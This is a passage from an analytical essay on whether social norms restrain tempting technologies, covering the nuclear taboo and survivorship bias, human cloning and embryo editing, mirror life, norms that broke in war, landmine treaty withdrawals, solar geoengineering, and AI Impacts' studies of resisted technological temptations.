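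None of these steps breaks the norm against use, and states built huge arsenals even as it grew stronger. But Tannenwald argues that arms control agreements helped to institutionalize the norm by restricting the circumstances in which governments could legitimately use nuclear weapons. Tests would also end one of the practices that set these weapons apart. In August 2026, Herzog still called the nuclear taboo the most prominent of the norms that limit weapons (*What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*). That is a fair description of its standing, but the absence of nuclear use since 1945 does not show how strong the taboo is.

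### Who is left to study the record

A general nuclear war would have killed many of the people who now study nuclear restraint and prevented many others from being born. Scholars are therefore much more likely to look back on a history without such a war, whether the risk was low or the world was lucky. This is a form of survivorship bias, the error of judging a risk only from the cases that survived it.

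Suppose the yearly chance of general nuclear war since 1945 was either 0.1 per cent or 2 per cent, and that both seem equally likely at first. The chance of going 81 years without such a war is about 92 per cent at the lower risk and 19 per cent at the higher. An observer on another planet, who would survive either way, could conclude from the absence of war that the lower figure is now almost five times as likely as the higher. But if a war would have left no one to look back, anyone who looks back will see that none happened, whatever the risk was. On this reasoning, they cannot tell from the absence of war alone which figure is right.

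Philosophers dispute how far this reasoning goes. Some argue that safer histories contain more observers, so one's own existence is evidence for a safer history, which cancels the bias. The bias is also only partial, because even a very large nuclear war would probably leave some people alive to write about it.

Survivorship bias hardly affects Tannenwald's cases. If Truman had used a nuclear weapon on the Yalu dam, or Nixon on a railway in North Vietnam, most of the world's historians would probably have lived to describe it. The record contains no such limited attacks, which is real evidence of restraint toward opponents without the bomb. The absence of a war between the superpowers is much weaker evidence that the world was safe, because such a war might have left few historians to describe it.

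Close calls give some information about why nuclear weapons have not been used that the record of non-use alone does not. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By several accounts, its captain wanted to fire and Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer, talked him out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Petrov later said he doubted that a real attack would begin with so few missiles. His caution owed more to that judgment than to any taboo. A norm against first use would not have stopped a colleague who believed the alarm, because he would have thought he was retaliating.

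## Human cloning and the editing of human embryos

Only governments have nuclear weapons, but a private fertility clinic could try to clone a person. Nobody has verified the birth of a cloned child in the thirty years since biologists cloned a sheep. Matthew Barnett cites the moratorium on human cloning as a pause that became a lasting ban. But unless cloning a child was at some point cheap, reasonably safe and something many people wanted, the case doesn't show that conviction can restrain a cheap technology.

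### How feasible cloning has become

To clone an animal, a biologist removes an unfertilized egg's nucleus, which contains nearly all of its genes, and replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal to be copied. If the egg develops into an embryo, a surrogate mother carries it. Ian Wilmut's team at the Roslin Institute in Scotland tried this with 277 sheep's eggs and obtained 29 embryos (Takala and Häyry 2025, *Pure Cloning*). The team transferred them to 13 ewes, one of which gave birth to Dolly in July 1996.

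Human embryos took longer to clone. In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov and his colleagues in Oregon cloned some and extracted stem cells, which can grow into any tissue of the body. Biologists had expected to need hundreds of eggs for a single line of stem cells, but one of Mitalipov's procedures succeeded nearly one time in five, according to a report in the American journal The New Atlantis that argues against all human cloning. In 2014 two other teams cloned embryos from the cells of adults, including a 75-year-old man. These embryos were only a few days old, however, and nobody knows how many would have survived a pregnancy.

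Experiments on monkeys give the best indication of how human cloning would go. The Oregon laboratory transferred 67 cloned rhesus embryos, and the only fetus that developed died about halfway through gestation. In 2018 a team in Shanghai reported the first two monkeys cloned from body cells, both long-tailed macaques. A year later the team cloned five more from a monkey whose genes it had edited to disturb the body clock, as *Embryo-Engineered Nonhuman Primate Models* describes. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, then tried the same approach on rhesus monkeys. One infant was born alive but died within a day. Many of the cloned embryos had faulty placentas, so the team moved the cells that form the body into the outer shell of an ordinary embryo, which supplied a healthy placenta. One monkey produced this way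 lived more than two years.

| Animals | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Surviving young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep (Dolly, 1996) | 29 | 13 | 1 |
| Long-tailed macaques (2018) | 79 | 21 | 2 |
| Gene-edited long-tailed macaques (2019) | 325 | 65 | 5 |
| Rhesus macaques, older method (2024) | 484 | 96 | 0 |
| Rhesus macaques, healthy placenta (2024) | 11 | 7 | 1 |

The 2018 row covers only clones of a fetus. The same team's results with adult cells are more relevant to anyone who wants to copy a living person. The team transferred 181 embryos cloned from adult cells, and the two infants that resulted soon died.

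Takala and Häyry are fairly optimistic about safety. They point out that researchers never confirmed the early fear that clones age prematurely, and they expect the technique to eventually become safe enough to test on humans. Liao's results suggest this won't happen soon. If the older rhesus method had the same results in humans, a doctor would recruit 96 women, start 22 pregnancies and end without a living child. The one success with the new method is encouraging, but a single birth is little evidence of how risky the method is.

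Cloning a human embryo has become fairly cheap, and many fertility clinics could buy the equipment and train somebody to use it. Cloning a child is still not cheap. It would require eggs and surrogates, which are much harder to obtain than the equipment, and it would involve failed pregnancies, which are much harder to accept.

### Laws, declarations and professional rules

Governments moved to restrict human cloning after news broke in February 1997 that Wilmut's team had cloned a sheep. A week later, President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked private laboratories to observe a voluntary moratorium. Three months after that, his bioethics commission concluded that trying to create a child this way was morally unacceptable "at this time". It recommended a ban that would lapse after three to five years, so that the country could reconsider. Congress never passed a ban,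 but it wrote the funding restriction into law. Elsewhere, by Takala and Häyry's count, fourteen countries introduced bans within a year, and more than thirty followed over the next few years.

Almost every government opposed the cloning of children, but an attempt to ban it by a binding world treaty failed. France and Germany proposed the treaty in 2001. The United States and many Catholic countries wanted it to ban cloning embryos for research as well, which Britain and China allowed. After the talks broke down, the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration in March 2005 that called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain and China voted against the declaration even though both prohibited the cloning of children, so the vote understates the strength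 of the norm.

Professional rules fill some of the gaps between national laws. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many funders and journals follow, prohibits reproductive cloning and places heritable embryo editing in a milder category, "currently not permitted". Fertility societies tell their members not to clone people. A scientist who tried to clone a child would therefore struggle to get a grant, find a clinic or publish in a respectable journal.

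People outside the profession do not depend on any of these. In December 2002, Clonaid, a company founded by a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created human life, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. It promised DNA tests but never produced them. In 2004 the fertility specialist Panayiotis Zavos said he had placed a cloned embryo in a woman's womb, but that she had not become pregnant. Nobody verified his claim either. The figures for monkeys make it unlikely that a human clone exists in secret, although she would look like any other child and her parents would have good reason to keep quiet.

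### Revulsion, danger and weak demand

Moral revulsion at human cloning is widespread. Since 2001, large majorities of Americans have told Gallup that it is morally wrong. But Takala and Häyry doubt that anyone can tell how deep this feeling goes, because people know that cloning is illegal and may simply think the ban is a sensible precaution. They note that the first birth from in vitro fertilization (IVF), in 1978, also caused some indignation, which faded. Revulsion also does not explain why Clonaid and Zavos, who felt none, have not shown that they cloned a child.

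The danger of cloning explains their failure better. It also explains much of the restraint among doctors, since few would knowingly cause dozens of miscarriages and newborn deaths to get one healthy baby. These doctors have internalized a general norm against harming patients, not a specific norm against cloning, so it would stop restraining them as soon as cloning became safe.

Demand has also been weak. A couple who cannot conceive can usually have a child through IVF, with donated eggs or sperm if necessary. According to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), IVF led to about 96,000 births in the United States in 2023. Scientists have also had a substitute for cloning since 2007, when they learned to turn ordinary human body cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells without using eggs or embryos. Wilmut himself announced in 2008 that he was moving to this method.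 Still, some people want copies enough to pay about $50,000 to clone a dead dog, and a few bereaved parents might pay far more to clone a child.

In the decision rule $B < K + pS + M$, cloning has had a small benefit $B$ for most people and a large access cost $K$, so an actor could abstain even with no internalized cost $M$. Cloning is therefore poor evidence that conviction alone can hold back a cheap technology. Revulsion probably had most of its effect earlier, by discouraging research that would have reduced $K$. No reputable laboratory has openly set out to make human reproductive cloning safe, and no major funder would pay for it, so $K has fallen only as fast as research on animals and stem cells has lowered it. But that research continues, and a norm against cloning children has not stopped biologists from cloning monkeys.

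### Philosophers who defend cloning

Ethicists were debating human cloning decades before Dolly. In 1966 the geneticist Joshua Lederberg recommended cloning as a way to improve the human race. The theologian Paul Ramsey objected that it would turn having children into manufacturing. Another theologian, Joseph Fletcher, welcomed it as an escape from the genetic lottery. In 1982 the philosopher Ruth Chadwick examined and rejected the main objections, including that cloning is unnatural, that it violates a person's right to be unique, and that it threatens the human gene pool.

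Defenders of cloning often point to identical twins, who share their genes, yet nobody thinks they lack dignity or individuality. They also argue that a cloned child could not have existed in any other way, so cloning cannot have made her worse off unless her life is worse than no life at all. Critics reply that a doctor can wrong people besides the child, above all the women who carry the failed pregnancies. They also fear that parents would expect a clone to repeat the life of the person she was copied from. Takala and Häyry separate "pure" cloning, which only copies a person, from cloning combined with genetic enhancement. They think both critics and defenders have mostly argued about the enhancement.

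The bioethicist Leon Kass defended the taboo in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), arguing that revulsion can express a moral insight that people cannot fully put into words. His opponents answer that many people once felt revulsion at interracial marriage, so revulsion alone cannot justify a taboo.

Most defenders of human cloning concede that trying to clone a child today would be too dangerous, so for now safety and the taboo both rule it out. If cloning became safe, the taboo could be justified only by other reasons, which philosophers have disputed for half a century. It might survive anyway, because people who hold a taboo do not reconsider it whenever someone offers an argument. But a taboo's survival does not show that it is justified, and if the defenders are right, this one would then deny some people the only genetically related child they could have.

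### He Jiankui's experiment

Editing an embryo is much easier than cloning one. Biologists adapted CRISPR for gene editing in 2012, and a clinic can inject it into an egg during ordinary IVF. Lucas Harrington, a scientist who later co-founded a company to develop embryo editing, estimated in 2024 that the procedure could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. The motive is also stronger, because editing might spare a child and all of that child's descendants an inherited disease, though they would also inherit any error. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit on gene editing declared that it would be irresponsible to create edited children before researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

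He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead three years later. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and tried to disable the CCR5 gene in their embryos to make the children resistant to the virus. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls, and a third edited child was born in 2019. The experiment met no serious medical need, since clinics can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm. Scientists who examined his data found that the edits did not match the natural mutation he had meant to copy.

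He Jiankui believed he was acting ethically, rather than cynically ignoring the norm for money. He wrote a set of ethical principles for embryo editing, hired a public relations adviser and apparently expected praise. He also relied on a 2017 report by the American national academies, which had concluded that trials might be permissible under strict conditions, most of which he did not meet. His case resembles the unilateralist's curse, since thousands of scientists could have tried embryo editing and the one who did had an unusually favorable view of its risks and benefits.

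Several scientists in the United States knew about He Jiankui's plan or the resulting pregnancy. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford gene-editing researcher, said he learned of the plan from He in early 2018 and strongly advised against it. Stephen Quake, He's former supervisor at Stanford, also knew of his ambition and urged him to get ethical approval. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email that April. Mello replied that He was putting the child's health at risk and asked to be left out of it. Stanford later found that its researchers had not taken part and had expressed serious concerns to He.

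None of them warned the public. They had internalized the norm well enough to object in private, but they were not sure whom to tell, and some believed that He Jiankui had proper approval or would take their advice. Biologists in 2018 had no metanorm like the one in Robert Axelrod's simulations, under which they could be punished for staying silent, and no obvious office where a worried colleague could report a foreign scientist.

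More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui's experiment within about a day, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. It found that he had forged ethical approval and practiced medicine without a license, and it also convicted two colleagues. China then amended its criminal law to make implanting an edited or cloned human embryo punishable by up to seven years in prison. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he also wanted to create edited babies, but Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. He has not reported a pregnancy, and nobody else has announced an edited child since He Jiankui's experiment.

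The norm against embryo editing had one known violator within six years of the arrival of a cheap tool, and the norm against cloning has had no confirmed violator in thirty years. The obvious explanation is that editing was cheaper and there was a better motive for it, but the norm against it was also weaker. Scientific bodies have mostly described editing as premature, while they describe cloning as wrong.

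### The companies that want edited embryos

By 2025, three American startups aimed to edit embryos for use in pregnancies, according to Undark: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, which Harrington co-founded. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who had worked on embryo editing for six years, told Undark that he had seen no sign of such plans before then. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics in New York.

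None of these companies has announced a pregnancy. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) described the work at Origin Genomics in late September as being at a very early stage. Origin's scientists extract stem cells from donated embryos and test which editing tools correct a mutation. The company said in its launch statement that it was focused solely on research. Preventive has raised $30 million, and its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, which relays British and American press reports, Preventive has considered doing early research in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates, but says it does not currently plan to implant embryos.

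The companies are challenging the norm in public, which He did only after breaking it. American law forbids the Food and Drug Administration to consider trials with edited embryos, and Tie hopes that her data will persuade Congress to change this. She told NPR that if the technology can be proven safe, "it is unethical to not pursue this research". In Philip Tetlock's terms, she presents editing as a tragic trade-off between the integrity of human inheritance and the health of children.

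It is less clear how many families need editing. Parents who carry a harmful mutation can usually have IVF and choose an embryo without it. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, thinks only a tiny fraction of patients would benefit from editing, according to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*. But selection works less well for some couples. The same article describes a California couple whose three rounds of IVF produced eight embryos with normal chromosomes, only three of which lacked the father's mutation. They wanted three or four children, but many embryos do not lead to a birth.

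Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, suspects that the companies' real business is improving healthy babies, for which demand could be far larger. Tie denies that this is Origin's aim. The law professor Alta Charo told NPR she fears "genome-editing tourism", in which parents travel to wherever the rules are loosest. Cheap editing would make that easier, because a small clinic in one permissive country could serve customers from all the others.

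Some commentators already consider embryo editing inevitable. In the Adam Smith Institute's *The implications of designer babies*, Madsen Pirie argues that editing will become cheaper, as reading a genome did, and that bans will only restrict it to people who can afford to fly abroad. Since nobody can stop it, he argues, people should embrace it. His prediction could help make itself come true, since a doctor who is convinced that competitors will soon offer editing has less reason to refuse. Public opinion may also be shifting. TecnoAndroid mentions a July 2026 European survey in which more people favored embryo editing than opposed it.

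The rule against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo before regulators allow it remains firm in 2026, and even the companies say they accept it. The older conviction that nobody should alter human inheritance at all has weakened considerably among the people best able to do so.

### Mirror life

Scientists began debating a prohibition on mirror life earlier than usual, before the technology existed or seemed close. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Antibodies, antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria might not work against it, so it could spread largely unchecked through people, crops and wild animals. But it would find fewer nutrients it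 could digest. Nobody has ever seen such an organism, so biologists infer the danger from what they know about ordinary ones.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and published a 299-page technical report alongside the article. Several of them had previously regarded a mirror organism as a long-term goal and changed their minds after studying the risks, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The US National Science Foundation had also supported that goal, awarding nearly $4 million in 2019 to two projects that aimed to build mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

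Since then the profession has partly acted on the warning. Several American funders have said they will not support work aimed at mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, and participants in a 2025 conference on biotechnology signed an appeal against creating it. Britain's main research funder went less far and added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism, and that experts think building one would take another 10 to 30 years.

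Scientists have given up little through this restraint so far, because nobody can build a mirror cell today. The history of embryo research suggests that such restraint may weaken once the work becomes possible. For decades, scientists agreed not to grow human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days, which was easy because no embryo survived that long. In 2016, two teams kept embryos alive for about 13 days. Five years later, the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket prohibition and said that committees could consider longer experiments case by case.

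Biologists have also paused work that they could already do. In 1974 leading geneticists asked their colleagues to stop some experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, and as far as anyone knows they complied. The pause lasted only until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, which replaced it with safety rules that regulators later relaxed when the feared accidents did not occur. A single escape of mirror life might be irreversible, so a ban on it would have to last much longer, with no experience of accidents to learn from. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist who helped to write the technical report, told AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, that everyone needs to agree on how to proceed.

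That will become harder if the price falls. Ireland reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so a wider range of people might attempt it. Proposals therefore do not rely on scientists' consciences alone. NTI's *Risky Business* suggests that suppliers of custom chemicals, synthetic enzymes and enzyme-design software screen their customers, a form of targeted verification. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* considers secrecy infeasible because the materials are available worldwide, and recommends that the United States work with China.

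The main objection to a broad ban is that it would stop useful research. Individual mirror molecules last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune reactions, so they could make good drugs. Nearly everyone in the debate would allow them, but they are also the parts from which someone would assemble a mirror cell. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, which would let a laboratory produce mirror proteins in quantity. That would be very valuable to drug makers, but it would also remove one of the largest obstacles to a living mirror cell. Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, argues in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) for clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping frameworks. A narrow ban on self-replicating cells would avoid the kind of dispute that defeated the cloning treaty, when governments agreed about cloning children but not about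 cloning embryos in the laboratory. But it would also let laboratories develop almost everything a violator would need.

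## Norms that broke, and the problem of choosing examples

People who think norms can restrain dangerous technologies usually cite chemical weapons, nuclear attack and human cloning. They picked these examples because the norms against them had mostly held, so the examples are almost no evidence of how often norms last. Suppose people have tried to establish fifty norms against tempting technologies. Someone looking for three successes would find them easily if forty of the norms had lasted, but would also find them if only five had. The three successes show that a norm can last, and their history may show how, but an estimate of how often norms last has to include the ones that broke.

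### Submarines and merchant ships

German submarines sank thousands of merchant ships in the First World War, many of them without warning. Governments later agreed that submarines must follow the same rules as surface warships. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 required a submarine to put the passengers and crew in a place of safety before sinking a merchant ship that had stopped when ordered. Lifeboats on the open sea did not count as a place of safety. A protocol of 1936 reaffirmed the rule, and Germany acceded to it.

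Submarines could hardly follow this rule and remain useful. A submarine is fragile on the surface, has no room for a ship's crew, and loses the advantage of surprise if it stops to give a warning. Robertson, writing on the law of naval warfare, adds that the law treated merchant ships and their crews as civilian, although their cargoes contributed greatly to the war effort. A country that needed to cut off its enemy's supplies would attack the ships anyway.

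The rule broke down within months of the outbreak of war in September 1939. The history website PHDN reproduces the Nuremberg tribunal's judgment on Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines. Britain armed many of its merchant ships, told them to report any submarine they sighted, and announced on 1 October 1939 that it had ordered them to ram submarines if possible. The tribunal declined to hold Dönitz guilty for attacking armed British ships. But he had also ordered his captains to sink neutral ships without warning inside certain zones and not to rescue survivors, and the tribunal found that both orders violated the protocol. The tribunal did not base his sentence on these violations, partly because the Allies had done much the same. In May 1940 Britain had announced that it would sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The United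 States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war, although its submarines carried written instructions to obey the protocol.

Jeffrey Legro attributed the different fates of the rules on gas and submarines to officers' beliefs about how to win wars. A paper presented at Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs points partly to how differently states used and talked about the two weapons. States also had far more to gain from breaking the rule on submarines, which had come close to cutting off Britain's food in 1917.

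### The bombing of cities

In September 1939, Britain, France and Germany promised President Roosevelt not to bomb civilians. They had no treaty to build on, because no government had ratified the rules for air warfare that jurists drafted at The Hague in 1922–23. Germany bombed Warsaw heavily within weeks. In western Europe the restraint lasted until May 1940, when Germany destroyed the center of Rotterdam and, a day later, Britain allowed its bombers to attack industry in the Ruhr. That August some German crews bombed London, apparently by mistake. Britain replied with a raid on Berlin, and in September Germany began its long bombing campaign against London.

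Bombers were also far too inaccurate to do much damage while sparing civilians. Wrage, in *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms*, recalls a joke among American crews that they could hit any city if it was big enough. In August 1941 a British review of aerial photographs found that only about one in three crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Britain could either stop bombing Germany, when it had few other ways to attack, or choose targets too large to miss. In February 1942, 29 months after the promise to Roosevelt, the government told its bomber crews to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, which in practice meant bombing city centers. Three years later American bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night and killed perhaps 100,000 people.

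Wrage argues that air forces observed bombing norms better in the wars of 1990–2004 because precision-guided weapons let a crew strike one building. If he is right, air forces returned to the norm when obeying it no longer meant giving up most of the military value of bombing. In the decision rule $B < K + pS + M$, a fall in $B$, the extra benefit of bombing a whole city, could explain the change without any rise in the internalized cost $M$.

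### The Soviet biological weapons program

Submarine captains and bomber crews broke their norms openly, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the norm against biological weapons for almost twenty years.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and signed on the first day. But the treaty provided no inspectors, and a state that suspected a breach could complain only to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. By 1974 the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization, to expand its weapons research. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had little firm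 evidence of the program until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

The government had never accepted this norm, so there was little to erode. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, an essay by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calls the program the best example of a government doing something widely viewed as unethical when it thinks it can get away with it. Inspections would have made whole factories harder to hide, though Syria's breaches of the chemical weapons treaty show that they would not have guaranteed compliance.

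The program is also evidence against the hope that large projects are safer because many people can object or inform. Almost nobody did in fifteen years, in a state that punished disclosure severely. Some staff also believed they were not breaking a shared rule. Ken Alibek, a doctor who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had assumed the United States was secretly making biological weapons too, and that he changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991. In Cristina Bicchieri's terms, he lacked the empirical expectation that others would comply, and a treaty without inspectors gave him no good reason to form one.

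### Landmines on Russia's border

Antipersonnel mines are among the cheapest weapons, and a simple one costs a few dollars. Members of the 1997 Ottawa Treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer them. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have destroyed their stockpiles, which together held more than 55 million mines. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but for years most large countries outside the treaty largely avoided using these mines.

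Russia used antipersonnel mines on a huge scale after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In March 2025 the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland soon announced the same intention. The Baltic states filed their withdrawals on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, as Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) records. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, so by 20 February 2026 all five had left, the first states ever to do so.

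The treaty does not let a state withdraw while it is at war, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls the suspension unlawful and reports that Ukraine has since produced and used antipersonnel mines, including types that drones can drop. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

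At least 22 other members of the treaty and more than 100 Nobel laureates voiced deep concern at the withdrawals, but none of the five governments changed its mind. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, objected that keeping such treaties in peacetime and leaving them when a threat appears undermines the whole of humanitarian law.

The treaty still has 162 members, and Lebanon joined in the middle of a conflict, but most members have no enemy whose army they need to slow down. Of the eight members that bordered Russia at the start of 2025, five left and Ukraine suspended the treaty. Norway stayed, as did Belarus, which is Russia's ally. The norm had gone largely untested among these countries for a quarter of a century, and most dropped it soon after they came to think they needed mines. They did so openly and by the treaty's own procedure, which suggests they still respected the law but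 no longer found the weapon unacceptable.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering is the closest available test case of a cheap technology that people refrain from using mainly because others disapprove. The usual proposal is to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere so that less sunlight reaches the ground. Volcanic eruptions have cooled the planet in the same way. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the average global temperature fell by slightly more than half a degree Celsius, according to Infostart's *Klímavédelem* (2026).

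Jeffrey Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that spraying would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and benefit the world by roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country might gain about $10 billion a year for itself, but no country has tried it.

For decades, most scientists avoided writing about geoengineering. Heninger reports that only one or two papers appeared each year before 2006. That year Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, published an editorial on it in the journal *Climatic Change*. Malm (2023) writes in *The Future Is the Termination Shock* that the editorial famously broke the taboo. By 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year. The taboo depended on what a small profession considered respectable, so one very respected member could end it.

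Opponents then concentrated on outdoor experiments. Heninger found two serious attempts between 2010 and 2023, neither of which went ahead. The better known was a Harvard project to release a little mineral dust from a balloon. Its team gave up a test flight in Sweden in 2021 after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people. Harvard ended the project in 2024. Heninger thinks large countries hold back mainly because nobody has measured the risks outdoors. Opponents also cite the lack of evidence on safety as a reason to refuse the experiments that could provide it.

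Disapproval may not be the whole explanation. The particles would cool the planet within months or a few years, so a government can wait until warming hurts more. Spraying would also be impossible to hide, and other countries might blame the country responsible for their droughts. Scientists disagree about whether the technology is tempting. Heninger considers its risks much smaller than those of continued warming. Kaufman (2025), in The Atlantic, reports that more than 40 experts warned in September 2025 that geoengineering was extremely unlikely to work and likely to have dangerous consequences. If they are right, governments have simply avoided a bad idea. But more than 120 scientists signed a response calling for more research.

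Since 2022 private companies have ignored the disapproval. Make Sunsets, an American startup, releases weather balloons filled with sulfur dioxide and sells "Cooling Credits" online, though its releases are far too small to affect the climate. Mexico announced a ban on such experiments in January 2023 after learning that the company had launched balloons there. A more serious company is Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American firm founded in 2023. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) reports that it has raised $75 million to develop its own reflective particles and a system for spreading them from aircraft. It hopes to sell the technology to governments and says it does not plan to deploy it itself. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported in March that the company planned to begin outdoor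 experiments as early as April 2026. Both companies work in the open, unlike He Jiankui, who concealed his experiment on embryos until the children were born.

Private investors can get around the main way scientists enforced the norm. Hundreds of researchers signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of the research, but private investors do not need a public agency's approval. International law does little to stop them either. Members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity have agreed to a moratorium on large-scale use, but according to IO+, this leaves small commercial research in a legal gray area.

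Public funders and established scientists are changing their minds too. In 2025 a British government agency announced about £57 million for research, including small outdoor experiments. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) sets out 45 research activities meant to establish whether anyone could ever use the technology responsibly. *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026) describes a three-day meeting in Reykjavik in October where more than 250 people discussed deliberate interventions in the climate.

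The taboo on writing about geoengineering broke in about three years, the norm against outdoor experiments is now weakening, and the norm against large-scale use remains intact. That last norm has had to restrain only a few actors, because spraying would cost a billion dollars a year for decades, which is cheap for a large state but not for a private group. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. Geoengineering is therefore good evidence about how well norms restrain governments that could easily afford a technology, but much weaker evidence about how well they would restrain a technology that thousands of people could use.

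### AI Impacts' search for resisted temptations

Heninger's study is part of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks systematically for cases where an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly fall on it, such as risks to strangers or ethical objections. This excludes technologies that were merely unprofitable or that mainly endangered their owners. By October 2023 the project had investigated three cases, which AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists with rough estimates of what people gave up.

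| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up | How restraint worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | International bodies and large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups blocked experiments |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
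| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards would take the blame for harm but get little credit for benefits |

The group concludes that norms work best when regulators can enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of its regulator might be fined and also lose its standing among doctors. Scientists have the most influence while a technology is new, because governments and the public look to them to decide what is acceptable. Norms are also mostly local, which is why France built many nuclear plants while Italy banned them.

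One of its findings concerns the fall in access cost. Builders usually learn to make a thing more cheaply as they make more of it. Nuclear plants followed this pattern until about 1970, when opposition and regulation slowed construction and therefore learning. American safety rules eventually made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Disapproval can thus keep a technology from becoming cheap, at least when people learn mainly by building it. A later essay, AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, similarly argues that regulators can prevent an invention much more easily than its spread, because copying is easier than inventing.

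The group's biggest doubt is whether anyone was really tempted. An earlier COVID-19 vaccine would have saved many lives, but its maker might have earned little more from it. A country that builds nuclear plants gets much of the benefit as cleaner air, which no company can sell. The restraint is less impressive than it looks because the trillions in the table are mostly benefits to society, and whoever made the decision stood to gain far less.

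The project also cannot show how often people resist such temptations, because it selects cases by their outcome. Its researchers brainstorm, ask around and search the literature for possible cases, then choose a promising one to study. A temptation to which everyone gave in would never qualify. The researchers do improve on the usual three examples by checking whether restraint required sacrifice.

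### Maas's survey of technologies left unbuilt

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, considered a wider range of cases. His essay on the history of restraint, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), covers technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, for whatever reason. His longlist at one point contained about 160 candidates, though he acknowledged that many still needed much more investigation.

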